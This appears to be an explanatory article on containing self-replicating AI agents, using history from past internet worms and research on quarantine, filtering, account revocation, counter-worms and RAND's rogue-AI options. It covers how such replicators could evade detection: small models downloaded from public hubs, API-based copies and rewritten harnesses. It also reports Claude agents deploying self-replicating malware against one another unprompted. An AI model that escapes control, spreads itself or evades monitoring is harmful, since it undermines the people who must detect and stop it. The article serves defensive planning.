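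Slammer, a worm from 2003, was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which data travels over the internet. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to 13.5 gigabytes, is about 36 million times as large. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects AI worms to leave two noticeable signs: multi-gigabyte files arriving at newly infected devices, and traffic between machines that wouldn't ordinarily communicate. For example, a TV box would look abnormal if it sent 13.5 gigabytes to a stranger's security camera, though not if it downloaded films all evening.

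Internet providers are in the best position to detect both large transfers and unusual connections, and they may need both signs. Suppose a provider serves 10 million homes, 1,000 of them infected, and a test for large transfers flags 95 per cent of the infected homes and 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 950 infected homes and 10,000 clean ones. If a test for unusual connections is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, both tests will flag about 900 infected homes and only about 10 clean ones.

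Smaller models weaken this advantage. A model with one billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 megabytes, about as much as ten minutes of high-definition video. If a copy downloads its weights from a public hub, the internet provider sees only an ordinary download from a popular site. The hub's operator, however, might notice thousands of TV boxes requesting the same model.

An API-based replicator is even harder to spot from network traffic. Its files are tiny, and its requests go to the same place as legitimate customers' requests, so the best evidence is in the model provider's records. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities.

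Once researchers capture a copy, they need to find something that every copy has and legitimate software lacks. The weights are a poor choice if the model is open-weight, because many people run the same file for ordinary purposes. The harness and instructions are more distinctive, but an agent can rewrite them.

Working out what is behind an attack may also take time. *Infinite Potential*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled, proliferating AI agents were responsible. A population that doubled every 28 hours would grow 64-fold in a week.

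### How quickly blocking has to start

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how quickly and how widely defenders would have to block a worm. The simulated worm was based on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. In the simulation, each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. The researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times and considered a defence completely effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, the worm reached no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

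"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compares two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each infected machine, so defenders have to detect every new infection separately. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a signature, a piece of data characteristic of the worm, so defenders can stop every copy after a single detection. With every network taking part, blacklisting worked if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering worked if they reacted within two hours.

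The 20-minute limit is the point at which the reproduction number, R, reaches 1. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine therefore found a new victim about every 20 minutes at first. If defenders blocked the infected machine sooner, it infected fewer than one other machine on average.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. For a worm making 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10 per cent required blacklisting to start within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

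Moore and colleagues then tested content filtering without assuming that every network would take part. They used a map of the internet's routes from the day Code Red spread and a reaction time of two hours. When the customers of 75 per cent of networks filtered their traffic, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. The 40 largest internet providers alone could keep it to less than 5 per cent of those machines, because so much traffic between other networks passes through theirs.

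Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent against a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread through the rest. The study concluded that defences would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all routes.

These results assume that the worm's content stays the same. If every copy looks different, content filtering does no better than blacklisting. Most internet traffic is also encrypted now, which hides its content from filters but not its size. Defenders could therefore look for large weight files even when they can't read them.

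### Slammer and slower replicators

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked machines that ran Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, they add that it spread too quickly for people to respond effectively.

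A team that needed a day to agree on a filter would have been almost a day too late to stop Slammer. If a replicator doubled every 28 hours, the number of copies would less than double during that day. If it doubled every week, the number would grow by about 10 per cent. Slower replication would also make blacklisting practical. If a copy takes 28 hours on average to install another, defenders can keep R below 1 by blocking each copy within about a day of its arrival.

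However, a slow replicator may go unnoticed for longer. Slammer flooded networks with traffic, so administrators knew within minutes that something was wrong. A replicator that doubled once a week and stayed hidden for 60 days would have about 380 copies before anyone began to respond. Defenders also can't count on replicators being slow, since Palisade's chain took less than an hour per hop on data-centre GPUs.

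### Patching and customer quarantine

Patching protects a machine permanently against one method of attack, but it takes time. After Code Red, most machines took 16 days to get the fix, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. In 2003, ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported that large organisations with offices in many places were expected to need weeks or months to patch against another worm, Blaster. In 16 days, a single copy that doubled every 28 hours would become about 13,000, while one that doubled every week would become about five. *Internet Quarantine* therefore treats blocking as a way to gain time for patching.

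A patch is less effective against an AI replicator that can look for another way in. The University of Toronto's experimental worm could use newly published security advisories while it was running, so announcing a weakness might help it enter machines whose owners had not yet installed the fix. Patching still reduces the number of possible hosts. Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher, told Engadget that "even misbehaving agents are going to have a hard time" against hardened devices. He recommends familiar measures such as patching, isolation and good passwords.

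If owners do nothing, their internet provider can quarantine their connection. Anthropic recommends the method that providers used against Mirai. The provider notifies the infected customer, limits the connection to a short list of safe websites, and redirects requests for any other page to clean-up instructions. Quarantine would prevent a weight-based replicator from sending its files to new hosts. It would also stop a model split across several homes, because the parts could no longer communicate.

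The devices in a home usually share one internet address, so a provider may have to restrict the whole household because of one infected TV box. This is a serious problem for people who work from home and for anyone the provider has flagged by mistake.

### Seizing servers and revoking accounts

Police can seize a server with a court order, which works well if every copy of a program depends on that server. A weight-based replicator that needs no outside instructions has no such server to seize. Even when a seizure doesn't stop a program, it can help defenders detect infected machines. Machines infected with Conficker, for example, revealed themselves by trying to contact addresses that defenders had taken over.

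A replicator that uses its model through an API depends on the model's provider, which can close its accounts. If the provider closes them one at a time, the remaining copies may react by getting new accounts. The provider might do better to identify as many accounts as possible and close them together, although the replicator could keep spreading in the meantime.

Closing accounts has other limits. If the replicator uses stolen login details, closing the accounts also cuts off the customers they belong to. Providers would have to work together, because a copy that loses access to one company's model may switch to another's. The replicator's files also remain on the host computers, so a copy that obtains a new login can resume unless the computer's owner removes it.

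### Welchia and programs that hunt other programs

Because owners clean their machines slowly, another option is to release a program that does it for them. Someone tried this in August 2003, while Blaster was spreading among Windows computers. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, a worm called Welchia entered computers through the same weakness as Blaster, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author had set it to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

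Welchia, also called Nachi, sent so many messages in search of machines to repair that it shut down the US Navy's unclassified computer system on 18 August, interrupting email and internet access. The next day, Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, warned universities that the worm was seriously slowing networks and that some institutions had temporarily blocked all messages of the type it used. Rowe (2003) replied that it had effectively stopped all traffic at Oakland University, where a power cut was also causing problems.

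Filters that blocked Welchia also broke a standard Windows tool for diagnosing network faults, because the worm's messages were the same size as the tool's, as Geo. (2003) explained in *Worm side effects*, a post to a security mailing list. Installing the patch against Blaster was not enough to keep Welchia out. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said in *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* that the worm was even more problematic than it appeared, because it could also enter through a second weakness.

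The Welchia worm largely disappeared because of its expiry date. *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (Van Dussen, 2004) estimates that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of infected machines. On the rest, the worm apparently removed itself when they restarted after 1 January. This is one network operator's estimate, but it suggests that an inherited expiry date can work on a large scale when copies don't change.

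Some of Welchia's problems would affect any counter-worm, because a counter-worm has to catch up with a program that started earlier. Suppose the original worm has 1,000 copies when defenders release the first copy of a counter-worm. If both double at the same rate, the original will have about a million copies by the time the counter-worm has 1,000, provided there are enough hosts. A counter-worm that doubled twice as fast would not catch up until each had about a million copies. It would have to search for hosts more aggressively, which is how Welchia overloaded networks.

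Import AI suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to fight hostile ones, as white blood cells fight infection. Such agents could adapt to replicators that a fixed program like Welchia would miss, but they would be harder to predict. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another, although nobody had asked them to attack anything. Agents with permission to attack other programs might also attack legitimate software that got in their way.

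A hunting program doesn't have to replicate. Owners can install it, as they do with antivirus software, or manufacturers can send it as an update. It then reaches only machines whose owners or manufacturers cooperate. But it can't spread out of control, and whoever distributes it can withdraw it.

### Partial shutdowns and RAND's assessment

The universities that blocked a whole type of message gave up one function of their networks to protect the rest. Defenders could go further and disconnect a company, a provider or a country. Disconnection is most useful early, when most copies are still in one place.

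Disconnecting a network keeps copies from leaving it but doesn't remove them. A replicator that carries its own model weights can keep running and spreading inside the network, while one that relies on an API stops unless it can still reach its model. If defenders reconnect the network before cleaning its machines, the copies start spreading to other networks again. The network might therefore have to stay disconnected until the clean-up is finished, which could take weeks. Cutting all traffic would also block patches, so defenders would need to leave some connections open.

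In Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND considers a much more extreme situation, in which an AI system has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people or governments. The paper examines three measures that a country could, in principle, take quickly and alone:

- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse:** a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area.
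- **A global internet shutdown:** disconnecting networks everywhere so that the AI can no longer spread or coordinate.
- **Specialised tool AI:** an AI system built for the narrow task of fighting the rogue one.

RAND found none of these options reliable or effective, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Each would be very hard to carry out and would involve great uncertainty and catastrophic collateral damage. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* reports that Vermeer thinks people are unprepared for a malicious AI that has spread across the world.

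A nuclear electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable infected machines could also disable hospitals and power grids, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for an attack. Copies outside its range would survive. A global internet shutdown would need the cooperation of thousands of network operators, and it would cut off defenders' own communications. Tool AI might do less damage, but it would have to find and defeat a capable program without causing the kind of disruption that Welchia did.

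RAND describes the paper as preliminary, and its conclusions apply to a worldwide catastrophe. A botnet of TV boxes would not justify such drastic measures, and quarantining the affected homes would be far cheaper.

### Plans for an outbreak

Anthropic's proposals from October 2026 rely mostly on existing security practice. Besides quarantine, Anthropic recommends rules for connected devices, such as automatic updates, longer support from manufacturers and no easily guessed default passwords, which the UK already bans. These rules would also leave conventional worms fewer hosts, so they would be worthwhile even if AI replicators arrived much later than Anthropic expects.

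Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately rehearsing for incidents in which rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. Some scenarios cover how to brief Congress afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable.

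Such exercises can prepare a company to find and close a replicator's accounts. But internet providers, device manufacturers and device owners would have to carry out most of the other steps, so they need to see the plan beforehand. Joint exercises could settle questions in advance, such as who may order a quarantine and how a model provider should pass evidence to an internet provider.

### Eradication or suppression

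Defenders can try to eradicate a replicator by removing every copy, or suppress it by keeping the population small. Suppression requires an R of about 1 or less for as long as any copies exist. Defenders need to know roughly how many copies there are and whether the number is rising, which they can learn from a random sample. If 100 million devices are vulnerable, and researchers test a random one million and find 100 infections, they can estimate that there are about 10,000 copies, give or take 2,000. Repeating the test every week would reveal any large increase.

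Confirming eradication is much harder. If a share p of devices is infected, the chance of finding no infections in n random tests is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so a clean sample of one million devices is still consistent with an infected share of three in a million, or about 300 infected devices in 100 million. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single remaining copy, researchers would have to test 95 per cent of devices with a method that never misses an infection.

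Defenders can also monitor network traffic for active copies. If an active copy has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed each day, it has about a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 60 days (0.95⁶⁰). But dormant copies, such as those in backups, produce no traffic, so defenders would have to keep watching for as long as someone might restore one, which could be years.

Suppression is easier to achieve, but removal has to continue indefinitely. If it stopped for a month, 300 copies that doubled every week would become almost 6,000. People may tolerate a small, unchanging population, as they have with Mozi, but tolerating one that can evolve resistance is riskier. Defenders would have to capture copies regularly, compare them with earlier ones and update their signatures. If they counted only copies that matched an old signature, the count could fall while a new variant spread.
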